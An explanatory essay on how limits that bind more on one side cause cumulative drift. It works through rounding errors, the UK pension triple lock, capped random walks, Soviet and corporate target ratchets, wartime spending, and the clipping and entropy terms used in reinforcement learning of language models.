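# How one-sided limits cause drift in systems that optimize

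## How a limit that binds on one side produces drift

A one-sided limit in practice stops or shrinks changes in one direction more than in the other. It can cause drift, which is movement in one direction that accumulates over many steps. A rule that slightly reduces every adjustment in one direction can eventually move a system far from where it started, even though no single adjustment looks wrong and nobody intended the result. The effect occurs in computer arithmetic, pension rules and the training of AI models, and people disagree about how much of the drift in such systems it explains.

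The Vancouver Stock Exchange launched a stock index in January 1982 at 1,000 points. On Friday, 25 November 1983, the index closed at 524.811, even though the average value of its shares had risen by about 10 percent, as Szpiro notes in *The Secret Life of Numbers* (2006). The index was wrong because the exchange calculated it to four decimals at each update and cut off the fourth instead of rounding. The next update then started from the shortened figure.

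The computer scientist Robert Floyd copied out the *Toronto Star*'s account of the affair in an unpublished note, *Many a nickle makes a muckle* (1985). The index often had as many as 3,000 updates a day, and it lost about a point a day. After a year it stood at 725 instead of the correct 960. When consultants corrected it after 22 months, it jumped by 574.081 points to 1,098.892.

Floyd checked whether such a small error could cause such a large loss. If the discarded digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, each truncation loses 0.00045 points on average, so about two thousand updates lose a whole point. At that rate, the full shortfall takes roughly 1.3 million updates, which is the right order of magnitude for 22 months of trading. The mechanism is not in doubt, although the newspaper's figures do not fit a perfectly steady loss, with 235 points lost in the first year and 339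 in the next ten months.

Rounding to the nearest third decimal would also have introduced an error at nearly every update, but some errors would have been upward and others downward. Over 1.3 million updates, they would typically have left the index about a third of a point out, instead of 574 points. However, always rounding a final 5 up adds 0.00005 points per update on average, enough to inflate the index by some 60 points over the same period. Rounding a final 5 to the neighbouring value with an even last digit removes that bias.

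Numerical analysts now have a more general remedy called stochastic rounding. The computer rounds up or down at random, favoring the nearer value so that the average error is zero. *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* (El Arar, Fasi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding π repeatedly, rounded to four significant digits. Ordinary rounding always uses 3.142, which is about 0.00041 too high. Stochastic rounding uses 3.142 about 59 percent of the time and 3.141 otherwise. In a sum of *n* terms, the worst-case error of ordinary rounding grows in proportion to *n*, but with high probability the error of stochastic rounding grows only as the square root of *n*.

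The technique is useful in training large language models, where parameter updates can be too small to register in low-precision numbers. *Reduced-Precision Stochastic Simulation for Mathematical Biology* (2026) describes the same problem in a simulation's clock. Once the elapsed time is large, each tick is smaller than half the gap between neighbouring numbers the computer can store, so rounding to the nearest drops every tick and the clock freezes. Although rounding to the nearest treats up and down alike, the errors all put the clock behind because it only moves forward.

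### Four kinds of limit, three conditions

Four kinds of limit will matter. A cap sets a maximum size for a value or a change and reduces anything larger to that maximum. A rate limit restricts how far an output can move in each step as it follows its input. A filter inspects candidates and discards some of them. An approval threshold is a requirement that a proposed change must meet before it takes effect, such as a two-thirds vote or a minimum gain on a test.

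A limit binds when it changes what would otherwise have happened. A speed limit of 120 does not bind a car doing 90. Whether a limit is one-sided therefore depends on the pushes against it as well as on where its bounds lie. Two equal bounds can have unequal effects if the pushes toward one side are larger.

A one-sided limit causes drift only when three conditions hold together. First, something must push the system both ways. If every push goes up, a cap on rises slows the climb, but the pushes set the direction. Second, the limit must bind more often, or cut more deeply, on one side. Third, each result must be the starting point for the next step, so that errors accumulate. If the Vancouver exchange had stored all four decimals and shortened only the printed figure, the error would never have exceeded 0.0009 points.

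The British state pension meets all three conditions when measured against wages. Each April it rises by inflation, earnings growth or 2.5 percent, whichever is highest, under a rule called the "triple lock". When earnings growth is highest, the pension keeps pace with wages. In other years it rises faster than wages, and it never loses that gain in later years. In *The Future of the Triple Lock*, the Labour politician Torsten Bell (2026) calls this a ratchet effect, meaning a process that moves easily one way and rarely or never moves back. Inflation or the 2.5 percent figure set the increase in eight of the rule's first 13 years, according to Pensions Age's *OBR figures prompt calls for govt to review state pension uprating*.

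Variation drives this kind of ratchet. Suppose earnings grow by 6 percent one year and 2 percent the next, while inflation runs at 2 percent and then 6. Both average 4 percent, but the pension rises by 6 percent every year and gains almost 4 percent on wages every two years. If both stayed at 4 percent, it would gain nothing. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the UK's budget watchdog, put the policy's cost at around three times initial expectations and blamed the volatility of inflation and earnings, in a statement quoted in the BBC's *UK's pension triple lock to cost three times more*.

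Bell objects to a pension that outgrows wages for ever, but he does not regret the climb so far. He credits that climb with reversing the pension's long decline against wages after Margaret Thatcher's government tied it to prices alone. The government has announced a change to the rule, which Miller (2026), in *How will the new triple lock work*, dates to 2030–31.

### A cap on a random walk

The arithmetic is easiest to see in a system with no purpose at all. Let a number start at zero and move at each step by +1 or −1, with equal chance. Left alone, it wanders and has no preferred direction. Now cap the rises at 0.5 and leave the falls as they are. If *s* is the step that chance proposes, the rule is

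$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \min(s_t,\ 0.5)$$

Half of the steps now add 0.5 and half subtract 1, so the mean step is (0.5 − 1)/2 = −0.25. After 100 steps the number is about −25, though it still varies by chance. Each step is 0.75 above or below the mean, so the standard deviation after *n* steps is 0.75√*n*, which is 7.5 after 100 steps.

The drift grows with *n* and the scatter only with its square root, so the drift is easier to detect in a longer record. After nine steps the two are equal, at 2.25 each, and an observer could easily attribute the movement to chance. After 100 steps the average displacement is more than three standard deviations from zero. If the cap is lowered to zero, the walk can only fall or stand still, and after 100 steps it has fallen by about 50.

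A one-sided limit does not by itself determine whether a system drifts or in which direction, because that also depends on the pushes. If rises are twice as likely as falls, the capped walk has a mean step of zero, because two rises of 0.5 offset one fall of 1. If rises are more likely still, the walk drifts upward despite the cap. If the steps are only 0.4 in either direction, the cap never binds.

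Many real systems also have a restoring force, meaning anything that pulls the system back, more strongly the further it has moved. Suppose the capped walk loses 5 percent of its distance from zero at every step:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.95\,x_t + \min(s_t,\ 0.5)$$

Near zero the pull is weaker than the cap's effect, so the average drifts down. At −5 the pull is 5 percent of 5, or 0.25, which offsets the cap's −0.25, and the drift stops. The average covers half of that distance in about 14 steps. The cap still binds as often as before, and the walk still fluctuates around −5 with a standard deviation of about 2.4. With a weaker pull the average settles further from zero. At 1 percent per step, it settles at −25.

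A different pattern appears when the limit applies to where the system may be. Take the original walk, with full steps of +1 and −1, and forbid it to go below zero. Percus and Percus, in *Maximum of a symmetric next neighbor walk on the nonnegative integers*, work out the average position of a walk that bounces back from such a floor. For large *n* it approaches

$$\sqrt{2n/\pi}$$

which is about 8 after 100 steps, with a standard deviation of about 6. (If a forbidden fall leaves the walk standing at zero instead of bouncing it to 1, the average is about half a step lower.) The floor pushes the walk up, but the further up the walk gets, the less often it meets the floor. After 100 steps the chance that it stands at zero is only about one in 13. The cap, by contrast, binds on half of all steps for ever, wherever the walk has got to.

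| Average position after | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises capped at 0.5 | −2.5 | −25 | −250 |
| The same cap, with a 5 percent pull back to zero | −2.0 | −5.0 | −5.0 |
| No cap, floor at zero | 2.5 | 8 | 25 |

Drift from a one-sided limit can be linear, bounded or slowing, and the three are hard to tell apart over the first ten steps. Extending an early rate of drift in a straight line gives the right result for the first row of the table, but is wrong by a factor of 40 or more for the second.

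Drift can also speed up if the system magnifies existing errors. Szpiro demonstrates this with a pocket calculator, which drops the digits it has no room for. Starting with 10, pressing the square-root key 25 times and then the square key 25 times gives about 9.992. With 33 presses of each, the result is about 5.573. Each squaring roughly doubles the relative error, so a few more presses turn a negligible loss into a large one.

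### A rate limit that falls faster than it rises

A cap discards the excess, so later steps don't restore the half-point it removes from a rise. A rate limit leaves the input unchanged, so the output can keep moving towards it. Engineers use rate limits to keep a motor, valve or control signal from changing too abruptly. MathWorks' *Rate Limiter*, the documentation for a component of the company's Simulink simulation software, describes a rule that compares the present input with the previous output. If the required change is too fast, the output moves by the maximum allowed. Rises and falls have separate limits, which default to 1 and −1 and can be set independently.

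Suppose the input is a target that is 10 for four steps, then 0 for four steps, and repeats, so its average is 5. The output can rise by at most 1 per step and fall by at most 3. Starting from 0, the output climbs to 4 while the target is 10. When the target drops, the output falls to 0 in two steps and stays there until the target rises again. Its values over the eight steps are 1, 2, 3, 4, 1, 0, 0 and 0, which average about 1.4. The starting point has no lasting effect. For example, an output that starts at 10 joins the same cycle after one round.

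Both limits bind in this example, and the output stays within the target's range. Its average is still far below the target's because it can rise by at most 4 points in four steps but can fall by 12. If the output could also rise by up to 3 per step, its average would be exactly 5. If the limits were swapped, so that it could rise by up to 3 and fall by up to 1, its average would be 8.6.

The gap does not grow from cycle to cycle, since the output cannot fall below a target of zero. But its size depends on how often the target changes. With 40 steps at each level instead of four, the output has time to catch up and averages 4.6. As with the pension, the same pair of limits has little effect unless conditions are volatile.

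### Terms from reinforcement learning

In AI, the clearest candidates for this kind of drift come from reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions, receives a score for the results and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The score is called the reward, and the rule that gives the probability of each possible action is called the policy. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its policy gives the probability of each possible next token. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the reward comes either from a second model that imitates human preferences or, in fields such as mathematics, from a check on whether the answer is right.

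A reward is hard to interpret without knowing what is normal for the question, so training uses the advantage, which is a sampled answer's reward minus the average reward of its group. Suppose a model answers the same problem four times, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If only the first answer is correct, the average is 0.25, so the first answer has an advantage of +0.75 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.25. Training then makes the tokens of the first answer more probable and those of the other three less probable.

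The four advantages add up to zero, so the update pushes in both directions, and the updated policy generates the answers for the next round. These are two of the three conditions for drift, and both hold before anyone adds a limit. Two widely used training methods, PPO (proximal policy optimization) and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), limit how far a single round of updates pushes a token's probability.

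The quantity that may drift in such a case is often entropy, a measure of how varied a policy's choices are. For a set of options with probabilities *p* it is

$$H = -\sum p \log_2 p$$

in units of bits. A policy that gives four tokens a probability of 25 percent each has an entropy of 2 bits. One that gives a single token 97 percent and the other three 1 percent each has about 0.24 bits, and will write nearly the same thing every time. Entropy collapse is a fall to near zero. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives the usual reason for avoiding it, which is that the policy may settle too early on a narrow and mediocre set of answers. A model that has stopped producing alternatives cannot learn that one of them was better.

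Filters and restoring forces have their counterparts here too. In rejection sampling, which Lambert describes as the most basic technique for training on human preferences, a reward model scores candidate answers and only those that pass the filter become training material. The commonest restoring force is a penalty on the distance between the current policy and the model from which training began. The system then maximizes

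$$\text{reward} - \beta \, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where π is the current policy, π_ref is the starting model, and D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart their probabilities are. The number β sets the strength of the pull. A large β holds the policy close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward, much as the 5 percent and 1 percent pulls let the capped walk settle at different distances.

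There are three views of one-sided limits, and they lead to different advice. The first is that such limits cause drift by themselves, so even when the pushes in each direction balance, a system that builds on its own results will move away from the side where the limit binds. The second is that the drift usually has another cause, such as pushes that were already unbalanced, or that it stops on its own once a restoring force has grown strong enough. The third is that unequal limits are right when errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other, in which case a system that ends up off-centre may be where its designers should want it.

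## The view that one-sided rules cause drift by themselves: the case from economics

Economists who hold that one-sided rules cause drift by themselves argue roughly by comparing two systems with the same people, wages and prices, which differ only in the rule that links one year to the next. If the system drifts under one rule and stays put under the other, the rule causes the drift. Some of these cases are simple enough to work through exactly.

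Economists use the term "ratchet effect" for two things. One is target ratcheting, in which a planner or employer raises the target after a good year, and people who expect this hold back. The other is the tendency of a quantity, such as public spending, to rise under pressure and not fall all the way back when the pressure ends. This second effect requires no foresight, whereas target ratcheting depends on people looking ahead and usually leads to too little output.

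### Soviet targets and the manager who holds back

Soviet planners gave each factory an output target, and managers earned bonuses for meeting or beating it. A factory that met its target got a higher one in later years, which weakened the manager's reason to try, as Bhaskar explains in *The Ratchet Effect Re-examined*. In *Factory and Manager in the USSR* (1957), the American economist Joseph Berliner drew on interviews with Soviet émigrés to describe how managers coped. They hid some of their factories' capacity while the planners were setting the target, and then avoided beating it by much, because very high output in one year would become the next year's minimum.

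Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, turned the manager's dilemma into a calculation over many periods. A simplified version needs only two rules. The manager earns a bonus *b* for each unit of output above the target, and loses *b* for each unit below it. Next year's target then moves by a share *L* of the gap between this year's output *y* and this year's target *q*:

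$$q_{t+1} = q_t + L\,(y_t - q_t)$$

Suppose the manager produces one extra unit this year and afterwards produces what the factory would have produced anyway. The extra unit earns *b* at once, and next year's target is higher by *L*. Since output has gone back to normal, the factory now does worse against its raised target, so the following revision takes back part of the increase. The target is higher by *L*(1 − *L*) in the second year, by *L*(1 − *L*)² in the third, and so on. Each of those amounts costs the manager *b* per unit. If the manager discounts the future at a rate *r* per year, the extra unit is worth

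$$b - b\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{L(1-L)^{k-1}}{(1+r)^k} \;=\; b - b\,\frac{L}{r+L} \;=\; b\,\frac{r}{r+L}$$

With a discount rate of 0.1 and half of any excess going into the next target, the manager's gain is 0.1/0.6, or one sixth of the bonus. The later increases in the target are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, which add up to one unit. The manager therefore eventually pays back the whole bonus, and gains only from having had the money early.

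The effect on output can be large. Suppose each extra unit earns the manager 60 roubles, and that he needs one rouble to make up for the effort of producing the first, two roubles for the second, and so on. He produces 60 extra units if the target is fixed, but only 10 with the moving target, because each extra unit is then worth only 10 roubles to him.

A planner who knew *r* and *L* could multiply the bonus by six and recover the missing 50 units. But the discount rate differs between managers, depending on how long each expects to stay. A manager with a one-in-three chance of leaving each year has less reason to worry about future targets, so the extra unit is worth about 57 percent of its bonus to them. A sixfold bonus would lead them to produce more than three times the output the planner wanted.

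### A planner who cannot make promises

Weitzman's planner announces the formula in advance and sticks to it. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole considered this unrealistic, because planners generally revise their terms as they see fit. In *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1983, published as a journal article in 1985), they studied what happens when there is no formula.

The model has two years and two kinds of firm, one more productive than the other, and only the firm knows which kind it is. Each year the planner sets a bonus per unit and a fixed payment or charge, and the firm decides how much to produce. The planner wants output but also wants to limit payments, because raising the money has a social cost. If the planner knows that a firm is the more productive kind, the second year's terms will leave it no profit. If the planner is unsure, the terms have to be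 mild enough for a less productive firm to stay in business. A more productive firm does well on those terms, so it can gain by passing for a less productive one.

Freixas and colleagues work through an example in which costs rise with the square of output. Suppose, to put numbers to it, that one firm is twice as productive as the other and that a unit of output is worth 10 to the planner after allowing for the cost of raising the money. At a bonus of 10 per unit, the weak firm maximizes its profit by producing 10 units and the productive firm by producing 20. A productive firm that produces only 10 gives up 25 in profit in the first year. If the planner then takes it for a weak firm, it makes 50 in the second year instead of nothing. That 50 is worth 45 today if the firm values next year's money at 90 percent of this year's. Since 45 is more than 25, at least some productive firms will hide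 their productivity.

To get every productive firm to reveal itself, the planner must offer a first-year bonus of at least 13.4, about a third more than a unit is worth. If the better firm is only 20 percent more productive than the weak one, the bonus must be at least 23.2, because hiding a small advantage costs a firm little. In some cases the planner does best to set terms so harsh that weak firms shut down in the first year, since a productive firm would then have to shut down too to pass for a weak one. Freixas and colleagues show that this can be the best policy even when a planner planning for a single year would keep both kinds of firm running.

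The weak firm never distorts its output, and even in the first year it produces what it would if there were no second year. Only the productive firm has a high capacity to hide, and it can hide it only by producing less. This planner has no written rule that favors increases over decreases, but the pressure on output is still one-sided, because high output proves that a firm has the capacity, while low output is much weaker evidence that it doesn't.

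A planner who could make a binding promise would never do worse by making one, since the promise could repeat the terms the planner would have chosen later. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners don't. Some may not realize what they would gain. Firms may not believe the promise, or a successor may not honor it, and a plan that provides for everything the planner might learn in the meantime is hard to write. Freixas and colleagues expect the same problem wherever one party learns about another over time. An efficient typist is soon given too much to type, and a regulator who sees a company's costs fall lowers the price it may charge. The effect depends on the worker or firm having nowhere else to go. In the experiments reported in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011), it nearly vanished once there was competition in the labor market.

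### Targets that rise faster than they fall

Neither model contains a one-sided limit of the kind that capped the random walk. Weitzman's rule is symmetric. With *L* at 0.5, a factory that beats its target by 10 units gets a target 5 units higher, and one that misses by 10 gets a target 5 units lower. If output is steady, the target settles at that output. The manager's restraint reduces output every year, but the annual loss doesn't grow. By the definition used here, that is a standing loss, not a drift, so Weitzman's result supports the view less directly than its name suggests.

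Unlike Weitzman's rule, the rules that companies actually use seem to be one-sided. Leone and Rock (2002), in *Empirical tests of budget ratcheting*, studied the business units of a large multinational and found that budgets rose more after a good year than they fell after an equally bad one. This evidence comes from a single company.

An asymmetric rule for adjusting a target can push it up even if the manager's motives play no part. In a simple example, a factory produces 110 units in good years and 90 in bad ones, with equal chance. If the target moves half of the way towards each year's output, it averages 100. If it moves half of the way after a good year but only a tenth after a bad one, it climbs, because at a target of 100 a good year adds 5 and a bad year takes off 1. It levels off, on average, at about 106.7, where a good year adds as much as a bad year takes off. The factory then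 falls short of its target by an average of 6.7 units a year, although nothing about the factory has changed. If the target can never fall, it creeps up towards 110, the output in a good year.

The rule alone causes this drift, though the drift is bounded. The asymmetry also gives managers a new reason to hold back. If the manager can move 10 units from the good years into the bad ones, and so report 100 every year, the target settles at 100 again. Managers of business units can do this with discretionary accruals, which are accounting judgments about when to record income or expenses. Leone and Rock examined how managers used them when budgets ratcheted.

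### Spending that does not come back down

War is the classic case of the other kind of ratchet. British public spending rose steeply in both world wars, and each time it settled afterwards at a higher share of national income than before. In *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961), Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman explained these increases by what taxpayers will tolerate. In ordinary times, resistance to higher taxes works like a cap on spending. A war makes much higher taxes acceptable, and people who have grown used to paying them do not insist on a full return to the old level, so the cap that returns with peace is higher. Peacock and Wiseman called this the displacement effect.

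In *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), the economic historian Robert Higgs extended the argument from spending to the powers of government in the United States. In his account, governments retreat after a crisis, but never completely. During an emergency they create agencies, whose staff and beneficiaries will defend them, and set precedents that they can build on in the next emergency. Opposition that would normally block a new program weakens in a crisis, but anyone who tries to abolish the program afterwards faces opposition at full strength. A file of rules can grow in the same way if adding a rule is easier than deleting one.

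Public spending can drift up considerably even if most of each increase is later reversed. Suppose each crisis raises spending by 10 percentage points of national income, and spending falls by 8 points afterwards. Someone who looks at any one crisis will see that most of the increase was reversed, but after five crises spending is 10 points higher.

It is hard to establish from the historical evidence that the ratchet caused the growth. There have been only a few crises on this scale, and nobody can observe what spending would have been without them. A government that was growing anyway, because voters wanted more schools and hospitals as they got richer, would also be larger after each war than before it.

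### The triple lock with its inputs held fixed

The triple lock does not have this difficulty, because the rule is public and anyone can run it on any history of wages and prices. Suppose inflation is zero for 20 years, and earnings grow by 0 percent and 5 percent in alternate years. In the years of no growth, the pension rises by the guaranteed 2.5 percent. In the others it rises by 5 percent, along with earnings. Over each pair of years it therefore gains 2.5 percent on earnings, and over ten pairs the gain is

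$$1.025^{10} - 1 \approx 0.28$$

or 28 percent. Earnings have gone up by 63 percent and the pension by 109 percent.

If earnings instead grew by a steady 2.47 percent a year, they would also end up 63 percent higher after 20 years. The guaranteed 2.5 percent would then be barely above earnings growth, and the pension would gain only 0.6 percent on earnings. Nearly all of the 28 percent gain therefore comes from applying the rule to ups and downs that cancel out in earnings themselves. Unlike a Soviet manager, a pensioner makes no decision here, so no change in anyone's behavior can explain the gain.

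The actual state pension rose by 89 percent between April 2011 and April 2026, while earnings rose by 66 percent and consumer prices by 60 percent, according to Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) figures reported by Rickman (2026) in *Is the state pension triple lock on borrowed time?* The pension therefore gained about 14 percent on earnings in 15 years, or 0.9 percent a year, compared with a little over 1.2 percent a year in the worked example.

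The gain would have been larger if the government had always applied the full rule. In 2021 the end of the furlough scheme, under which the state had paid part of the wages of workers on temporary leave, distorted the statistics and pushed measured earnings growth up to 8.4 percent. Ministers suspended the earnings element for a year and raised the pension by 3.1 percent instead. If they had applied the rule as written, and all later percentage increases had been the same, the pension would now be 99 percent higher than in 2011, and its gain on earnings would be about 20 percent. When an error makes one of the three figures the highest, a rule that always uses the highest figure carries that error into every later pension.

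Rickman reports that Steve Webb, the pensions minister when the policy began, has replied that the pension was supposed to rise. But nobody chose how far it would rise. In a statement quoted by GB News, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) blamed the cost overrun on both volatility and earnings growth that was lower than in the two decades before the policy. Lower earnings growth lets the 2.5 percent guarantee take effect more often.

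### What it costs, and the rule that will replace it

The estimated cost of the triple lock depends on the alternative it is compared with. By the end of the decade, it will cost about £15.5 billion a year more than a link to earnings alone. Rickman attributes that figure to the OBR's July 2026 report, and the BBC had reported the same amount a year earlier. In 2025, the OBR estimated that the triple lock would cost £22.9 billion a year more than a link to prices by 2029–30.

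The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) projects that state pension spending will rise from 5 percent of GDP in 2030–31 to 8.6 percent in 2075–76 if the triple lock stays, or to around 7 percent if pensions are linked to average earnings instead. The rise to 7 percent would come from an ageing population, not from the ratchet. The OBR calculated the lock's effect from the past volatility of inflation and earnings, and it presents such projections as illustrations of future pressures, not as forecasts. An IFS estimate that Rickman quotes shows how uncertain they are, putting the lock's extra cost in 2050 at anywhere from £5 billion to £40 billion a year in today's terms.

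The OBR published its projection in July 2026, two months before the government announced that it would change the rule. From April 2030 the pension will rise each year by inflation or 2.5 percent, whichever is higher, plus anything more that it needs to keep the value relative to earnings that it reaches in 2029–30. Bell puts the saving at £15 billion a year by 2040 and £50 billion in 2050, in the money of those years. The government had not yet introduced the legislation by 22 October 2026, according to Full Fact's *Has the government legislated to ‘adjust’ the state pension triple lock?* (2026)

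The new rule still has three elements, and the pension will still never fall in cash terms, but the earnings element has a different starting point. The present rule applies earnings growth to last year's pension, including whatever that pension has already gained on earnings. The new rule compares the pension with a fixed share of earnings. A pension that has got ahead of earnings in a bad year for wages will rise by the minimum until wages have caught up.

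In the example with alternating growth, this removes nearly all of the drift. In a year when earnings don't grow, the pension rises by 2.5 percent, which puts it above its fixed ratio to earnings. The next year, earnings rise by 5 percent, but the pension needs to rise by only about 2.4 percent to return to the ratio, so the 2.5 percent guarantee applies again. The pension therefore rises by 2.5 percent every year, and after 20 years it has gained 0.6 percent on earnings instead of 28 percent. The IFS has proposed a similar link to earnings, and Rickman reports that Australia already uses such a framework.

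The table compares the two rules on four histories of earnings, with inflation at zero throughout.

| Growth in earnings over 20 years | Pension's gain on earnings, present rule | Pension's gain on earnings, new rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% and 5% in alternate years | 28% | 0.6% |
| 2.47% every year | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| 3% and 5% in alternate years | 0% | 0% |
| 1% every year | 34% | 34% |

The first row is the best evidence in this section that a rule can cause drift by itself, because the two columns have the same wages, prices and guaranteed minimum and differ only in the reference point. In the third row earnings vary too, but they never grow by less than 2.5 percent, so the guarantee never takes effect and neither rule produces drift.

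The last row is less favorable to the view. When earnings grow by only 1 percent every year, the pension gains 34 percent under either rule, because there is never a good year in which wages could catch up. Changing the reference point does not help if the minimum increase exceeds earnings growth year after year. The drift then comes from how high the government set the minimum and does not depend on variation in earnings.

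## The view that drift has other causes or stops on its own

Sceptics accept that a one-sided limit can cause drift, as the triple lock does when earnings growth varies, but they doubt that such limits explain most of the drift in other systems. A quantity that keeps rising may be following conditions that keep changing. Most systems also contain something that pulls them back, and people who know about a ratchet change their behavior in ways that can weaken it. If the sceptics are right, removing the limit from a drifting system will often make little difference to the drift.

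### Telling a trend from a ratchet

Suppose a town has a rule against cutting its library budget, and the budget rises ten years in a row. The rule cannot have caused the rises, because all it can do is turn a cut into a standstill. If the council were as likely to want a cut as a rise each year, the budget would rise in about five of the ten years and stay the same in the rest. The chance of ten straight rises would be 1 in 1,024, the same as without the rule. An unbroken run of rises therefore points to a trend. The council probably wanted to spend more every year, in which case the rule never prevented a cut.

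The total increase is no better as evidence, because all three towns in the table start with a budget of £100,000 and reach £130,000 after ten years under the rule.

| Change the council wants | After ten years, with the rule | After ten years, without it | Effect of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| +£3,000 every year | £130,000 | £130,000 | none |
| +£6,000 and −£2,000 in alternate years | £130,000 | £120,000 | £10,000 |
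| +£6,000 and −£6,000 in alternate years | £130,000 | £100,000 | £30,000 |

The first town can be identified from its accounts because they show no years without a change. The other two towns have identical accounts, with a rise of £6,000 every other year and no change in between, yet the rule explains a third of the increase in one and all of it in the other. To tell them apart, someone would have to lift the rule without changing what the councils want.

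The example also shows how a restoring force can stop the drift. Suppose the council aims for a budget level instead of a change, alternating between £106,000 and £100,000. Under the rule, the budget rises to £106,000 in the first year and stays there. The rule still blocks a cut every second year, but it never keeps the budget more than £6,000 above the council's target.

Keeping everything else fixed is harder when people know about the rule. A council that cannot reverse a rise may agree only to small ones, so replaying its past decisions without the rule would give the wrong answer. A sound comparison needs inputs that the rule doesn't affect, like the wages and prices in the triple-lock calculation, or an experiment that imposes the rule on some people and not on others. A similar comparison, between training with clipping and training without it, is central to the dispute over why some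 language models improve when trained on random rewards.

### Did wars ratchet up public spending?

Tests of Peacock and Wiseman's displacement effect, in which wars leave public spending permanently higher, have to separate it from other causes of government growth. The main rival explanation is Wagner's law. Adolph Wagner, a nineteenth-century German economist, expected government's share of national income to rise as a country grew richer, because a more complex economy would need more regulation and richer people would want more education and culture.

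Durevall and Henrekson (2010), in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure*, tested both Wagner's law and the ratchet on Sweden from 1800 and the United Kingdom from 1830. To look for a ratchet, they separated years when income per head was above its trend from years when it was below. A ratchet requires the spending share to rise more in bad times than it falls in good ones. For the ratchet to replace Wagner's law as the explanation, these uneven responses must also account for all of the growth of government.

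They found no general ratchet in Britain and Sweden. The First World War left spending higher in both countries, but a similar step appears in Britain after the Second World War only if one ignores the existing upward trend. Sweden's spending share peaked in the economic crises of 1982 and 1993, and fell after each. Britain's rose from the late 1950s until the early 1980s, then fell back to its mid-1970s level.

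In Britain after 1948, spending responses to good and bad times did differ, although the evidence is weak by the usual statistical standards. Durevall and Henrekson calculate that the difference added close to 10 percentage points to the spending share by 1984, or 70 percent of its total growth. But the difference came from rapid increases in good times, whereas the ratchet theory predicts rapid increases in bad times.

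Wagner's law did only somewhat better. It fits the data from about 1860 to the mid-1970s, while governments were building up public education and health care, but not before or after. Durevall and Henrekson could explain the later period only by accounting for how many people were of school age or retired. A state that provides schools and pensions spends more when it has more children and pensioners, and can spend less when it has fewer.

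Funashima (2015), in *Wagner's law versus displacement effect*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Funashima separated long-term movements in the data, those lasting eight years or more, from shorter ones. He attributed long-term growth in spending to Wagner's law where it followed long-term growth in income, and to displacement where it appeared around a war or depression and did not match the pattern in income. By this test, displacement accounts for most of the growth of government in six of ten countries, including Sweden and the United Kingdom. Australia and Denmark did not fit, and Chile and Mexico had no sudden jumps to test.

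The two studies disagree partly because they test for different things. Funashima's test is about timing, so the effects of any other lasting change during the wars would also count as displacement. Britain, for example, gave the vote to all adult men and many women in 1918, and poorer voters may want more public spending whether or not a war has made them used to high taxes. Durevall and Henrekson looked for the uneven response itself, but mostly in ordinary booms and recessions, which are a poor test of a theory about world wars.

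Henry and Olekalns (2010), in *Peacock and Wiseman's displacement hypothesis*, found four abrupt changes in the behavior of Britain's government spending share since 1836, only two of which coincided with major upheavals. Wars may well have raised spending permanently on a few occasions, especially in 1914–18, but the evidence is too weak to show that the ratchet is the main cause of big government.

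### Targets that rise without getting harder

The evidence that companies ratchet their targets came largely from studies of single firms, such as Leone and Rock's. For *Earnings Targets and Annual Bonus Incentives* (2012), Indjejikian, Matějka and colleagues surveyed executives at 666 American companies and business units, most of them privately owned. They compared each one's 2008 profit with its target for that year, then looked at its 2009 target. The table gives each group's median profits and targets as a percentage of sales.

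| Profitability and result in 2008 | Profit minus target, 2008 | Change in target for 2009 | Executives' estimate of their chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher, met target | +1.33 | 0 | 70% |
| Higher, missed target | −2.78 | −2.08 | 50% |
| Lower, met target | +0.26 | +0.05 | 62.5% |
| Lower, missed target | −2.72 | −0.42 | 40% |

The sample as a whole showed little or no sign of a ratchet. Less profitable businesses raised targets after success and hardly lowered them after failure, while more profitable ones lowered targets after failure and hardly raised them after success. Indjejikian and colleagues interpret this as a kind of commitment to let successful managers keep relatively easy targets, so that they have no reason to hide what they can do. The planners in Freixas and colleagues' model could not make such a commitment.

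The survey took place during the 2009 recession and covers a single round of revisions, so it cannot show what happens over a decade. It does not show that firms treat good and bad years alike, either. A firm that lowers its target after every miss and leaves it alone after every success also has a one-sided rule, and its target would drift down if it kept to that rule.

*The Ratchet Effect* (2024) covers a longer and calmer period, using nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019. It found strong evidence that targets go up after a good year, yet managers who had done well tended to find the next target easier. Both can be true when most of an improvement lasts. Suppose a manager with a target of 100 achieves 110 and expects to achieve 108 next year. A new target of 104 is higher than the old one, but the manager expects to beat it. The rise in the target is then a delayed response to a real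 change in the business, and gives the manager no reason to hold back.

A test that only checks whether targets rise after good years would count this manager's firm as evidence of a harmful ratchet. The model in *The Ratchet Effect* shows that tests used in earlier studies can find such an effect where there is none.

### Who holds back

Charness and colleagues studied hidden ability in a laboratory game with several periods, in which an employer who saw high output could then demand more or pay less. Workers restricted their output substantially when there was no competition in the labor market. Competition almost eliminated this restriction, whether market conditions favored the firms or the workers.

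The earlier example of the productive firm shows why an outside offer helps. Posing as a weak firm cost it 25 and brought in 50 a year later, worth 45 today. Now suppose a rival buyer would leave a firm known to be productive with a profit of 30 in the second year. The planner has to match that, so hiding gains the firm only 20, worth 18 today, which is less than the 25 it costs. Workers competing for scarce jobs have a different reason not to hide their ability, since one who pretends to be weak may lose the job to someone else.

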